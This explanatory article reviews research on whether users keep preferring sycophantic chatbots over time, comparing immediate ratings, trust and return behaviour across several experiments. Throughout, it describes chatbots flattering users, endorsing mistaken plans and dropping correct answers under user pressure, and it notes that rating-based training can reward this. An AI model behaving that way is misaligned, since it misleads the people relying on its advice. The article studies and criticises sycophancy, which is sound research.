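# Do users keep preferring chatbots that flatter them? Immediate ratings and trust over time

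## What user ratings record and what lasting trust means

Users of AI chatbots often give higher ratings to answers that agree with them, validate them or praise them. Researchers use the term "sycophancy" for a chatbot's tendency to give such answers whether or not they are warranted. Most of the evidence that people like sycophancy comes from ratings they gave during a conversation or minutes afterwards. Far fewer studies have examined whether they would stand by those ratings a month later.

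Suppose a tenant asks a chatbot whether to give notice on her flat before signing the lease on the next one. The chatbot says the plan is sound and that she is clearly a very organised person. She presses thumbs-up and sends the notice that evening. Five weeks later, the new landlord has picked someone else and she is sleeping on a friend's sofa.

Her thumbs-up is an immediate rating, a judgement of quality, satisfaction or liking that a user gives during a conversation or right after it. If someone asked her now what she thinks of the conversation, her answer would be a delayed rating, and probably a worse one. She acted on the chatbot's advice when she sent the notice, which is reliance, and researchers measure it by what people do. Stated trust is what she says about the chatbot. It divides into performance trust, which concerns competence, and moral trust, which concerns integrity. She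 may well have lost performance trust but kept moral trust. She would also say that she won't ask it about housing again, which is her return intention. But the next morning she opens it to draft an angry email to the landlord, which is actual return.

Ratings, stated trust and continued use can differ without contradiction, so a study that measures only one of them has not measured the others. People can easily mistake a higher rating for evidence that users trust a chatbot or will keep coming back to it. Lasting trust here means stated trust and reliance that persist after time has passed and the user has had some chance to find out how the advice turned out.

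That last part needs outcome feedback, which is information from outside the conversation that shows whether the answer was right or the advice worked. The lost flat is outcome feedback, but it changes the tenant's view of the chatbot only if she connects the two, and she might blame the landlord instead. A delayed rating isn't necessarily more accurate either, since people also mark down reasonable advice that turned out badly by chance.

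How much people say they trust a source can differ from how much it sways them, even within a single sitting. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, showed 801 people a reply to an imagined personal conflict and told some of them that a human had written it and others that an AI had. Participants reported less trust when they believed the reply came from an AI, but a reply that took their side shifted their view of who was in the right about as much under either label.

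### Agreement and flattery

The chatbot's reply to the tenant contained both agreement and flattery. Calling her plan sound was agreement, which means siding with the user's opinion, answer or action. Calling her organised was flattery, which is a manner of replying with compliments and praise. Either can occur alone. A chatbot can compliment a thoughtful question and then advise against the plan, or it can approve the plan briefly without praising the user.

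The distinction between complimenting users and adapting to their opinions matters for ratings because the two can interact. In *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, Sun and Wang (2025) had 224 people discuss self-driving cars with one of four versions of a chatbot. It either adapted to the participant's opinion or kept giving both sides, and it either complimented them or stayed neutral in tone. Participants rated how authentic it seemed on a seven-point scale. Among the complimentary versions, the one that adapted scored lower than the balanced one (3.55 against 4.03). Among the neutral versions, the one that adapted scored higher (4.09 against 3.71). This is one modest experiment, and the compliments can't have been very striking, because participants rated the complimentary versions only slightly more complimentary than the neutral ones (4.97 against 4.81). Still, the result is a reason to distrust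 any single score for "sycophancy".

The two parts sometimes overlap. According to *Sycophantic Praise* (2026), most of models' excessive praise is about the user's work and decisions. For example, telling someone that their weak essay is brilliant both compliments them and judges the essay.

Agreement isn't a fault in itself, either. The same reply would have been correct if the tenant had already signed the new lease. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) therefore counts agreement as sycophantic only when the model echoes a claim that contradicts the answer it would otherwise give, and tests only questions that the model answers correctly under a neutral prompt. This method works for factual questions but is less useful for leases and quarrels, which have no answer key. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) instead labels each user claim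 with categories such as valid, invalid, contested or unverifiable, and counts agreement as inappropriate when the response fails to challenge a claim that needed correction.

### How ratings are collected and used

Deployed chatbots usually collect ratings through an optional icon under the answer, which most people don't press. On Meta's chatbot, users can attach a heart to a message, and *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 0.1% of messages receive one. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), which uses thumbs data from Anthropic's chatbot Claude, adds that each rating applies to a whole conversation and that nobody knows how the same user would have rated a different answer. The tenant's thumbs-up could be for the verdict, the compliment or the speed, and the rating doesn't record which.

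Experimenters avoid some of this by having every participant fill in scales after the chat. In the live study by Cheng and colleagues, 800 people spent eight rounds discussing a real conflict from their own lives, then rated response quality and how likely they were to use the model for similar questions, each from 1 to 7. The preprint under the same title by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) lists ten trust items on a scale from 0 to 7. Four (dependable, capable, consistent and meticulous) make up performance trust, and the other six, including truthful, considerate and genuine, make up moral trust.

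Which chatbot users rate highest can depend on the quality they are asked to rate. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), a strongly sycophantic persona averaged 4.47 out of 5 for respect, against 3.66 for an objective one. But the baseline persona had the highest averages for satisfaction (4.41) and trust (4.26).

The remaining method is to show someone two answers and ask which is better. On Chatbot Arena, an open website, real users vote between answers that usually come from different models. For its HH-RLHF dataset, Anthropic had crowdworkers pick the more helpful response as if they had written the request themselves. These workers would not face the consequences of following the advice, so no later event could change their ratings.

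Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) found in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* that matching the user's views was among the best predictors of which answer people preferred in the Anthropic data, although people also favored truthful answers. The effect looks smaller and less consistent in a newer analysis by Bhattacharjee and colleagues, who subtracted the share of comparisons in which people preferred the less agreeable answer from the share in which they preferred the more agreeable one. The gap was 10.6 percentage points in HH-RLHF, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment, a dataset from annotators in five countries. Ties were the most common result in all three. Much, but not all, of the preference for agreement occurred where agreement was appropriate. When users made invalid claims about moral or personal matters, the gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena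 and slightly negative in Community Alignment.

Developers use these ratings in training and when deciding what to release. They train a preference model on people's choices between answers so that it can predict which ones people would pick, then use reinforcement learning to push the chatbot towards answers that score well. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an additional reward signal in one GPT-4o update, which the company withdrew within days as too sycophantic. Before a launch, OpenAI also gives the new version to a small group of users and looks at their thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. At Meta, Han and colleagues trained a model to predict when users would react to an answer with a heart. Across ten versions of the chatbot, the model's scores correlated at 0.95 with changes in how often users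 gave hearts, and the researchers recommend checking those scores, alongside other tests, before a release. Developers collect nearly all of this information before users know how the advice turned out, as when a tenant is still waiting for a landlord's decision.

Immediate ratings carry some information about later behaviour. Han and colleagues compared users' reactions on their first day with whether they were active between days 8 and 14. Users whose share of hearts was 10 percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of returning. The same difference in thumbs-up went with 5% higher odds, and in thumbs-down with 7% lower odds. For a user with an even chance of returning, 8% higher odds means a probability of about 52% instead of 50%. The analysis controlled for how much people used the chatbot on day one, but people who give more hearts may simply like chatbots. It also counts all hearts,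 whatever the reason for them, so it can't show that flattery brings users back.

### Three ways time could correct the preference

Even if users prefer the flattering chatbot on day one, that preference could disappear over time because they tire of it, because they learn that its answers were wrong, or because disappointed users leave. Each of these shows up differently in the data.

Users can tire of flattery without learning how the chatbot's advice turned out. The tenth "great question" grates even if every answer was correct. To measure this, researchers have to keep the same people talking to the same chatbot and collect a rating after every session. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, did so over twelve sessions in three weeks. Novelty wears off with any chatbot, so ratings of the sycophantic one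 have to fall faster than ratings of a comparison chatbot to show that users are tiring of the flattery.

If users are learning that the chatbot misled them, their ratings and reliance should drop fairly abruptly after they find out about an error, and hold steady among similar users who don't find out. The drop should also be concentrated in conversations where the chatbot was wrong. If users turn against correct answers in a flattering tone just as much, they are probably tired of the tone. The cleanest test randomly assigns which users are told how the advice turned out, later asks users to rate the old conversation, and measures whether they follow the chatbot's next piece of advice.

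A chatbot's average rating can rise because unhappy users leave. If 70 of 100 users rate it 6 and the other 30 rate it 3, the average is 5.1. If 20 of the unhappy users then quit, the average rises to 5.6, even though nobody has changed their rating. To show that this is happening with a sycophantic chatbot, a study would need to find that users leave it at a higher rate than the comparison chatbot, and that those who leave gave low ratings or reported low trust. In the study by Ibrahim and colleagues, 15.7% of participants with a chatbot failed to complete all twelve sessions, with no significant difference between the types of chatbot. But participants earned a bonus for finishing, so this is weak evidence about customers who can switch apps for free.

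The results of all these tests depend on which chatbot the sycophantic one is compared with. A neutral chatbot is instructed to neither affirm nor challenge the user. A challenging chatbot is instructed to question the user's view and offer counterarguments. A default chatbot has no special instructions about agreement and is usually already somewhat sycophantic.

### Scale points, percentages and Cohen's d

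Studies report the size of a preference in three ways, and the same result can look large in one and small in another. If users of a sycophantic chatbot rate it 5.5 on average on a scale from 1 to 7, and users of a neutral one rate theirs 5.0, the difference is 0.5 scale points. The percentage difference in means is 10%, because 0.5 is a tenth of 5.0. Cohen's d divides the difference by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual ratings spread around their average. With a standard deviation of 1.25, d is 0.4. If the ratings are also bell-shaped, a randomly chosen user of the sycophantic chatbot would give a higher rating than a randomly chosen user of the neutral one about 61% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no difference.

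Percentage differences between average ratings deserve the most suspicion because they depend on how the scale is numbered. On a scale from 1 to 7, an average of 5.5 is 10% higher than an average of 5.0. If the same scale is numbered from 0 to 6, the averages become 4.5 and 4.0, and the difference becomes 12.5%, even though no one has changed an answer. Percentages are also easy to misread. In the live study by Cheng and colleagues, return likelihood was 13% higher after the sycophantic chat. This means that the average rating of intention to return was 0.61 points higher, not that 13% more people came back.

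Cohen's d can also mislead, because it depends on how much people's answers vary. Ibrahim and colleagues report one effect of 0.37 points with a d of 0.19, and another of 0.19 points (5.51 against 5.70) with a d of 0.20. The first effect is about twice as large in points, but its d is no larger because answers to that question varied more. To calculate d, they divide the difference in points by the spread of participants' averages for measures answered repeatedly, and by the spread of single answers for one-off measures. Averages vary less than single answers, so the same difference in points can yield a larger d in the repeated measures.

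This matters most when ratings change over time. Three weeks later, the imaginary sycophantic chatbot's average might have fallen by 0.3 points to 5.2, and the neutral one's by 0.1 to 4.9. The sycophantic chatbot's advantage would then have shrunk from 0.5 to 0.3. If the unhappiest users had quit in the meantime, the remaining ratings might also be closer together, with a standard deviation of, say, 0.75. In that case, d would still be 0.4, as it was at the start.

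## Measuring the first reaction in a single conversation

Cheng and colleagues asked the same people how good a chatbot's answers were, how much they trusted its competence and its integrity, and whether they would use it again. They ran three experiments with 2,405 participants in the United States and published the results in *Science* in March 2026. In two experiments, people read one reply to an imagined conflict, and in the other they chatted about a conflict of their own. The 2025 preprint covers only 1,604 people because it lacks one of the imagined-conflict experiments. Where the two versions overlap, they give the same estimates of how much the chatbot's agreement raised each rating.

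### Imagined conflicts

The imagined conflicts came from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and strangers judge whether they behaved badly. The researchers, who used OpenAI's GPT-4o throughout, picked four posts in which the forum blamed the writer but the model did not. In one, a man announces his wife's pregnancy at a family Christmas, three weeks after his sister-in-law's miscarriage. Participants put themselves in the writer's place and read either GPT-4o's reply, which said the writer had done nothing wrong, or a rewritten version that sided with the forum.

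One experiment, with 804 people, also varied the tone, so that half of the replies sounded like a machine and half like a close friend. The other, with 801 people, used only the machine-like replies and varied whether they were labeled as human or AI.

The agreeing reply was bad advice by the forum's standard, but it swayed participants. In the tone experiment, those who read its machine-like version rated themselves 2.07 points more in the right on a seven-point scale and were 1.34 points less willing to apologise or make amends. Participants also wrote a letter to the other person in the dispute, and half of those who had read an agreeing reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with three quarters of those who had read a disagreeing one.

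They nevertheless rated the agreeing reply higher on every measure. The table shows the differences in points, along with the results of the live experiment, in which people discussed their own conflicts. Participants rated quality and intention to return from 1 to 7, and the trust items from 0 to 7.

| Advantage of agreement, in scale points | Imagined conflict, tone varied | Imagined conflict, label varied | Own conflict, live chat |
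|---|---|---|---|
| Quality | 0.64 | 0.90 | 0.46 |
| Performance trust | 0.47 | 0.68 | 0.43 |
| Moral trust | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.45 |
| Return intention | 0.83 | 0.96 | 0.61 |

All twelve differences are statistically significant, but the figures for the tone experiment apply only to the machine-like replies. The preprint by Cheng and colleagues also reports how much each effect changed when the reply sounded like a friend, and adding that change to the original figure gives the effect for friendly replies. When replies were friendly, agreement raised return intention by only 0.26 points and quality by 0.22. Friendly replies earned about as much moral trust when they told people they were in the wrong as when they took their side. Similarly, in Sun and Wang's study, a complimentary chatbot seemed less authentic when it also adapted to users' opinions.

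These estimates for friendly replies are uncertain. The change in return intention could plausibly be anything from almost nothing to more than a full point. After correcting for the number of tests, the *Science* article treats only the change in moral trust as significant. It gives that change as −0.57, but the preprint gives −0.63 for moral trust and −0.57 for return intention. Still, the 0.83 figure describes agreement in a flat, machine-like voice, which many chatbots don't use. The 13% increase in return intention that the article reports for this experiment averages over both tones and corresponds to about 0.54 points.

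In the label experiment, the human label raised moral trust by 1.09 points, which is more than agreement did.

### Conflicts from participants' own lives

For the live experiment, the researchers accepted only people who had been through something "very similar" to one of four everyday disputes, such as going to an ex's art show without telling one's partner or not inviting a sibling to a party. This requirement ruled out 881 of the 1,713 people they recruited. They chose mild disputes in which either side could have a point, partly to avoid distressing anyone.

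The 800 people in the final sample each talked to one of two versions of GPT-4o. The researchers instructed the sycophantic version to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other to treat them as unreasonable, unjustified and morally unacceptable. Both versions had to stay polite and empathic, and neither could suggest an action unless the user asked about one.

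The experiment compared a chatbot that backed people with one that blamed them. The gap in ratings could reflect pleasure at being backed, irritation at being blamed, or both, and the experiment can't separate the two. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral version and explain that people often took "neutral" replies as approval.

Each chatbot's verdict was also fixed in advance, so it would have been the same however the participant had behaved. If most participants had behaved reasonably, the agreeing chatbot would have been right more often and would have deserved part of its higher rating. There was no forum vote on these conflicts to check this against. The agreeing chatbot left people 1.03 points more convinced that they were in the right and 0.49 points less willing to make amends, but whether that was bad for them depends on what they had done.

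In the preprint's analysis of the conversations, the agreeing chatbot raised the other person's perspective in fewer than 10% of its messages, far less often than the disagreeing chatbot. This is a sign of worse guidance regardless of who was right, because most people who ask for advice about a quarrel could benefit from considering that perspective. But the evidence that people gave higher ratings to worse advice comes mainly from the imagined conflicts.

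A personal stake doesn't seem to have changed how much people appreciated agreement. The advantage in quality was 0.46 points in the live chats and 0.42, averaged across both tones, in the tone experiment.

### What 0.46 points means in users

The 0.46 is a regression coefficient. Because the regression's only predictor is which chatbot the person got, the coefficient is the difference between two average ratings. Users of the agreeing chatbot rated its quality 0.46 points higher on average, on a scale from 1 to 7.

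The percentage requires the average for the disagreeing chatbot. The regression tables in the preprint imply that it was about 5.3, which puts the agreeing chatbot just under 5.8. Dividing 0.46 by 5.3 gives roughly 9%, which matches the published figure. (A rating of 5.3 out of 7 is also quite respectable for a chatbot that has just spent eight rounds telling people they were in the wrong.)

The average rating would rise by 0.46 points if 46 users in 100 gave one point more, say a 6 instead of a 5, or if 23 in 100 gave two points more, while the rest gave the same rating to either chatbot. The 95% confidence interval, the range of differences reasonably compatible with the data, runs from 0.27 to 0.66. If everyone who changed their rating gave one point more, that would be between 27 and 66 users in 100.

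A developer who only counts satisfied users would see a smaller change. With two groups of about 400, the width of the confidence interval implies a standard deviation of about 1.4. If the ratings followed a bell curve, around 58% of the agreeing chatbot's users would give it a 6 or a 7, compared with around 45% of the disagreeing chatbot's users, a difference of 13 satisfied users in every 100. This figure is rough because real ratings tend to cluster at the top of the scale, but it is probably closer to what a thumbs-up counter would register than the 46 or the 9%.

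Return intention rose by 13%, from an average of about 4.8 to 5.4. This was a larger rise than the one in quality ratings, but people's answers about returning also varied more, with a standard deviation of about 2, so the two effects are practically equal when expressed as Cohen's d (0.31 and 0.33).

The topic of the conversation made a difference of similar size. People who talked about having left someone out rated their chatbot's quality 0.38 points higher than people who talked about interfering in someone else's business, after accounting for which chatbot they used. Agreement affects ratings, but the average rating on a dashboard could change by nearly as much because users had started asking about different things.

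### Liking a chatbot and learning from it

Quality, trust and return intention all rose together in these experiments, but self-reported learning may not follow the same pattern. In an experiment published online in *Computers in Human Behavior* in October 2026, Hall and Hart (2026) had 438 people choose a romantic or relationship problem they cared about and discuss it with one of three chatbots. One validated the user's thinking, one challenged it, and the third was a popular model with its default behaviour. People who used the challenging chatbot reported learning the most.

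In *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다*, a Korean article about the experiment, Lee (2026) reports that people were more drawn to the validating chatbot, enjoyed the conversation more and were keener to use it again. Those who talked to the challenging chatbot felt they had learned more. They also wrote longer messages and developed their thoughts further, which Hall and Hart interpret as a sign that they were thinking harder about the problem.

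Lee gives no effect sizes, so we can't tell whether the challenging chatbot lost by a little or a lot. Participants' feeling that they had learned something is also an immediate rating, and nobody tested whether they understood their relationships any better. The longer messages are actual behaviour, but people also write more when they are defending themselves.

Even so, users might rank these two chatbots in the opposite order if they were asked "Did this help you think about the problem?" instead of how satisfied they were.

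The default chatbot had similar results to the validating one for attraction, enjoyment and signs of effortful thinking. Lee says Hall and Hart lean towards the view that default chatbots are like this because people want validation. That may well be right, but their experiment only shows that people like validation. It didn't examine how developers trained the default model.

### Agreement that looks like neutrality

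In politics, people also seem to mistake agreement for fairness. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* reports three experiments in which 3,285 people discussed political topics with AI models. Participants preferred chatbots that validated their views to ones that challenged them, and chose to talk to the validating ones. They considered those chatbots unbiased and the challenging ones highly biased.

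Cheng and colleagues showed each participant only one chatbot or reply, so "people prefer the agreeing chatbot" means that one group gave higher ratings than another, not that anyone chose between the two. When Ibrahim and colleagues let people choose between response styles, most also picked the sycophantic one, because it made them feel understood and not because its advice was better.

PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average* describes one of the political experiments, in which 1,183 participants talked to chatbots that either supplied facts or merely validated or disagreed with them. Across the research as a whole, one-sided facts made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, while validation explained why they enjoyed the chats. Ratings may therefore not penalise slanted answers. If people enjoy a chat because it validates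 them, a developer could make the facts more balanced and keep the validation, and the enjoyment ratings might hardly change.

After live chats about personal conflicts, Cheng and colleagues counted how many participants described the chatbot as objective, fair or unbiased when writing freely about it. In the group whose chatbot always took their side, 7% did, compared with 8% in the group whose chatbot blamed them, a difference well within chance. Unlike in politics, people didn't single out the chatbot that blamed them as biased. But they were also no less likely to call the agreeable chatbot fair, even though it would have sided with them whatever they had done. The count includes only people who raised the subject themselves, so we know little about what the other 90% or so thought.

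Users who think a chatbot's assessment is fair are partly rating that supposed fairness, so their ratings might fall if they learned it wasn't. At the end of the live experiment, the researchers told every participant that they had assigned the chatbot's stance and that it wasn't a real judgement of what the person had done, but they had already collected the last rating. The preprint suggests that preferences may shift once people can see the sycophancy, much as people stop trusting a friend whose praise turns out to be insincere. Asking for another rating after the debriefing would have been a first test of that idea.

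### Saying you would come back

Return intention is the only one of these ratings that concerns the future, but it may not predict whether people return. Participants in the live experiment couldn't go back, because the chatbot existed only inside the survey and the conversation ended after eight rounds. They had come for a $4 payment, and saying they would return committed them to nothing. A real user who wants advice about a quarrel has to think of the chatbot at the right moment and choose it over a rival app or a friend. The researchers asked about using it "for similar questions", and most people rarely need advice about something as specific as a quarrel with their partner over an ex's art show.

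The answers also depend heavily on people's general attitudes towards AI. In one of the preprint's analyses, each additional point on a scale of these attitudes was associated with a 0.43-point higher intention to return, while talking to the agreeing chatbot added 0.51 points. An enthusiast whom the chatbot criticised may well have reported a stronger intention to return than a sceptic whom it praised.

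Adjusting for these attitudes and other personal traits also reduced the agreeing chatbot's advantage in performance trust from 0.43 to 0.30 points. Cheng and colleagues point out that the adjusted estimates stay within the original margins of error, and the advantage remains statistically significant. Its true size is hard to determine because participants answered the questions about AI after the chat. If a pleasant conversation made them warmer towards AI in general, the adjustment removes part of the effect the researchers wanted to measure.

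Cheng and colleagues measured whether people intended to return, but not whether they did, so the difference between return intentions of 5.4 and 4.8 can't be converted into a number of returning users. Han and colleagues did check which users of Meta's chatbot came back.

Participants in the live chats knew more about their conflict than most people who ask for advice, because it had already happened. Many would have known how the other person reacted. But they filled in the scales straight after the conversation, so they couldn't know how things would go if they acted on the chatbot's view. Someone who decides that evening not to apologise to her brother may not find out whether that was wise until she next sees him.

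## Choosing the comparison chatbot and the amount of flattery

The live experiment by Cheng and colleagues had no neutral chatbot, so "users prefer sycophancy" could mean that users rated a chatbot higher for agreeing with them or lower for disagreeing. Users rated the quality of the chatbot that took their side at nearly 5.8 and the one that blamed them at about 5.3. If a third group had rated a neutral chatbot at about 5.3, the gap would have come from users liking agreement, whereas a rating of nearly 5.8 would have meant that it came from users disliking disagreement.

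Developers should care whether users reward flattery or only penalise disagreement, because adding more flattery raises ratings only if users reward it. If they only penalise disagreement, the chatbot just has to avoid telling people they are wrong.

The two preferences might also change differently over time. Users could gradually stop rewarding flattery just because it is repeated, but they seem more likely to stop penalizing disagreement when the critical chatbot turns out to be right. Single-session experiments can't test these predictions, but they can show which preference users start with.

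### What each comparison tests

If users rated a challenging chatbot 5.0 on average, a neutral one 5.4, and both the default and an openly sycophantic one 5.7, the sycophantic chatbot's measured advantage would depend on the comparison. For the same users, a researcher would correctly report an advantage of 0.7 points over the challenging chatbot, 0.3 over the neutral one, and none over the default.

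Comparing a flattering chatbot with one that challenges users measures the reward for agreement and the penalty for disagreement together. Comparing it with a neutral chatbot isolates the reward, which is why Ibrahim and colleagues included one and gave all their chatbots the same instructions about tone. Comparing it with a default chatbot tests the more practical question of whether ratings would rise if a developer made today's chatbot more agreeable. The default is usually somewhat sycophantic already, so finding no difference doesn't mean that users are indifferent to flattery, since they may already be getting enough of it.

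How neutral a chatbot seems also depends on the topic. Neutral replies about a quarrel can come across as approval, but in Sun and Wang's self-driving car experiment, a chatbot that kept giving both sides seems to have come across as contrary. Its users scored higher than users of the adapting chatbot (2.75 against 2.09) on reactance, the irritation and fault-finding that people show when they feel someone is pushing them.

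Researchers can check for this by asking participants how much the chatbot adjusted to their views. When Sun and Wang did so, participants rated the adapting chatbot 4.58 out of 7 and the balanced one 4.01, a modest difference given how much the chatbots' prompts differed.

### Four personas and no reward above the default

In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain turned one model, GPT-5.4-mini, into four chatbots by changing its system prompt, the instructions a model receives before a conversation starts. They told the objective chatbot to put accuracy ahead of agreement, point out flawed reasoning and hold its position unless the user gave a good reason to change it. The soft-sycophantic chatbot had to lead with agreement and raise concerns gently. The hard-sycophantic chatbot had to agree even when it had doubts, and never say that the user was wrong. The baseline was the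 default chatbot, with no added instructions.

The researchers ran the personas through published tests before showing them to anyone. On one set of prompts about personal and social situations, the default already validated the user 78% of the time. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, a simulated user kept pushing a different answer after the model had given its own. The default ended up with the correct answer 59.6% of the time and the hard-sycophantic persona 8.7%. On a general knowledge test without such pressure, all four personas scored between 53% and 54.4%, so the prompts had changed how firmly the model stuck to its answers but had little effect on its general knowledge.

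In the opinion study, 200 people each discussed three policy proposals with one of the personas. The proposals were stronger content moderation on social media, a four-day working week and a ban on single-use plastics. After each discussion, participants rated the chatbot from 1 to 5. The last two columns of the table show how many points higher participants rated each persona than the objective one, adjusted for the topic and for the participant's initial opinion, confidence and familiarity with it.

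| Persona | Validates the user | Correct after repeated pressure | Respect, compared with objective | Satisfaction, compared with objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 50% | 81.9% | – | – |
| Default | 78% | 59.6% | +0.78 | +0.64 |
| Soft-sycophantic | 94% | 44.7% | +0.71 | +0.47 |
| Hard-sycophantic | 94% | 8.7% | +0.81 | +0.52 |

Almost all of the difference in ratings is between the objective persona and the default. By subtraction, the two sycophantic personas scored 0.17 and 0.12 points below the default on satisfaction, and within 0.1 points of it on respect. None of these differences is statistically significant. On trust, the default scored 0.52 points higher than the objective persona, and the sycophantic personas again did no better than the default.

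Participants seem to have penalized disagreement without rewarding extra flattery. The objective persona seems to have challenged participants' opinions, since their confidence in those opinions fell in 13.9% of its discussions, compared with 3.6% of the default's.

However, this comparison could easily miss a small increase in ratings from flattery. The default averaged 4.41 out of 5 for satisfaction, so a chatbot that users liked more had little room to score higher. Each persona also had only about 50 users, and the margins of error around the differences in the table are roughly 0.25 to 0.3 points.

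Users who felt that the objective persona treated their opinion with less respect may have been reacting to its curtness rather than its disagreement. Naveed and Fain told it to skip unnecessary praise and keep its answers short, while they told both sycophantic personas to be warm. They acknowledge that their prompts didn't separate tone from agreement.

The accuracy figures come from a benchmark whose answers no participant saw, and the ratings come from discussions of policies with no correct answer, so the accuracy column doesn't prove that people prefer a chatbot that gives wrong answers. The study does show that an immediate rating reveals little about this kind of reliability. Someone who preferred the default to the objective persona because it was more respectful also chose the one that ended up wrong on 40% of the pressured questions instead of 18%, and she couldn't have learned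 this from the conversation.

A further 198 people used the personas for feedback on two emails, one about a wrong delivery and one about noisy neighbours. Here the researchers measured the drafts and didn't analyse ratings. People using the objective persona added about 15 words to their drafts, compared with 7 to 9 for the others, but the final emails were of similar quality. If the researchers had asked these users for ratings later, the finished emails would have given them little reason to favour the objective persona.

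### Agreement with and without compliments

Sun and Wang varied agreement and compliments separately, which Naveed and Fain didn't do. Agreement made their neutral-sounding chatbot seem more authentic and their complimentary one less so. They conclude that agreement also raised trust in the neutral chatbot and lowered it in the complimentary one.

Sun and Wang based their conclusion about trust on an indirect effect. Adapting to the user's opinion raised the neutral chatbot's perceived authenticity by 0.38 points and lowered the complimentary one's by 0.48, a difference of 0.86. People who found the chatbot more authentic also tended to trust it more. From these two relationships, Sun and Wang estimate that the effect of adapting on trust in the chatbot's competence, through authenticity, was 0.16 points lower when the chatbot was complimentary. The confidence interval runs from 0.01 to 0.37,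 so the difference could be close to zero.

Dividing 0.16 by 0.86 suggests that each point of authenticity raised trust by roughly 0.2 points. By that estimate, losing authenticity lowered trust in the complimentary chatbot by about 0.09 points on a seven-point scale, and gaining it raised trust in the neutral one by about 0.07.

Agreement also lowered reactance, and Sun and Wang estimate that this raised trust in the chatbot's competence by 0.25 points, more than the complimentary chatbot lost by seeming inauthentic. The estimates can't simply be added together, because a user who is irritated with a chatbot probably also finds it less sincere. But agreement may still have increased trust on balance, even when it came with compliments. Participants also rated authenticity and trust in the same questionnaire, so anyone who disliked the chatbot could have marked it down on both.

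The written comments make the authenticity result more believable. Twenty-six participants were sceptical of the chatbot that both agreed and complimented, which is close to half of that group if the four groups were about equal in size. One compared it to a "yes man" whom people tend not to take seriously. A man whose chatbot agreed in a neutral tone thought it agreed because he was making good points, but it had been prompted to emphasise only the benefits of self-driving cars to supporters and only the risks to sceptics.

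Users may therefore trust agreement more when they take it for an independent judgement, and compliments can reveal that it isn't one. A developer who removed the compliments but kept the agreement might produce a chatbot that users trust more and that misleads them just as much.

### A more sycophantic chatbot that users liked slightly less

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) used decisions that economists often study, rather than opinions or quarrels. Its 1,510 participants each made ten decisions, drawn at random from a set of 30. The set included splitting $1,000 between a savings account and a stock fund, estimating a taxpayer's bill, and choosing how much of $3 to send to a stranger. Participants first said which way they were leaning. In about two thirds of the tasks, they then talked to a chatbot for two and a half to four minutes before deciding.

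Conlon and Schwardmann used two versions of a chatbot. They designed the default to resemble consumer products such as ChatGPT. The more sycophantic version had the same prompt plus an instruction to help people feel confident in their leaning and their reasons for it. In the average conversation, 62% of the points the default raised supported the participant's leaning, and the extra instruction increased this to 77%.

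Participants rated how useful and how enjoyable each chat was, from 1 to 5. They then chose whether a future conversation should use the same chatbot or a different one. For a randomly selected 1% of participants, one of these choices determined which chatbot they got. The choice is a better measure than return intention because it could affect which chatbot a participant used, though only for a few minutes.

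The more sycophantic chatbot scored 0.07 points lower for usefulness and 0.03 points lower for enjoyment. Average scores were about 3.5. People were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to choose it again (the average across both versions was 65%), but this difference falls short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

These effects are tiny. A drop of 0.07 points is equivalent to seven chats in every hundred losing one point. But the experiment covered about 10,000 chats, enough to estimate the effects fairly precisely. The standard error for reuse implies that the true effect of the extra sycophancy lies between a fall of about three percentage points and no change. These results give developers no evidence that making the default more agreeable would win users. Switching from GPT-4o to the newer GPT-5.2 had much larger effects, raising usefulness by 0.18 points, enjoyment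 by 0.12 and reuse by more than five percentage points.

In tasks without an objectively correct answer, the extra sycophancy made participants more certain of their decisions. Talking to the default version raised their certainty by 0.13 standard deviations, and talking to the more sycophantic version raised it by 0.20. Participants still rated the more sycophantic version as less useful, possibly because they noticed they were getting less information. It mentioned fewer checkable facts and, in tasks with a correct answer, gave that answer less often.

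As in the other experiments, the ratings were immediate. Participants gave them right after each decision, before any payoff could show whether they had chosen well, and still rated the flattering chatbot slightly lower. The experiment had no neutral or challenging version, so it doesn't show whether participants would have liked a less sycophantic chatbot even more.

### How experienced users might discount sycophancy

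The default chatbot mostly supported what people were already inclined to do, but it brought people with opposite leanings closer together, by about 0.2 standard deviations. Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 researchers, most of whom predicted that it would drive these people apart. To explain the result, they propose a model in which users expect slanted advice and correct for it.

Suppose two people are deciding what share of their savings to invest. The first leans towards 70% and the second towards 30%. The chatbot's information points to 50%, but it shifts its advice ten points towards each user's leaning, so it recommends 60% to the first and 40% to the second. If both expect this shift, they undo it, and each reads the advice as 50%. If they give equal weight to the advice and their own initial view, they settle on 60% and 40%. The gap between them falls from 40 points to 20, as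 it would have with an unbiased chatbot.

If the chatbot shifts its advice by 25 points while both users still expect ten, they read its messages as 65% and 35% and end up at 67.5% and 32.5%. The gap between them shrinks only to 35 points. Users who expect no slant are also worse off. With the original ten-point shift, they take the 60% and 40% at face value and end up 30 points apart.

In general, the change in the gap is

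*w* × [2 × (actual shift − expected shift) − initial gap],

where *w* is the weight that users give to the advice. This weight is lower when the size of the shift is hard to predict. In the model, sycophancy that users expect does no harm on average, but erratic sycophancy makes the advice less worth listening to.

If people learn what to expect through practice, frequent users should be better at correcting for the slant. The data for the default chatbot fit this. It brought people who use AI at least weekly closer together by 0.26 standard deviations, compared with 0.10 for those who use it less. The difference is statistically significant, but people chose how often to use AI, so frequent users may differ in other ways that make them better at using advice.

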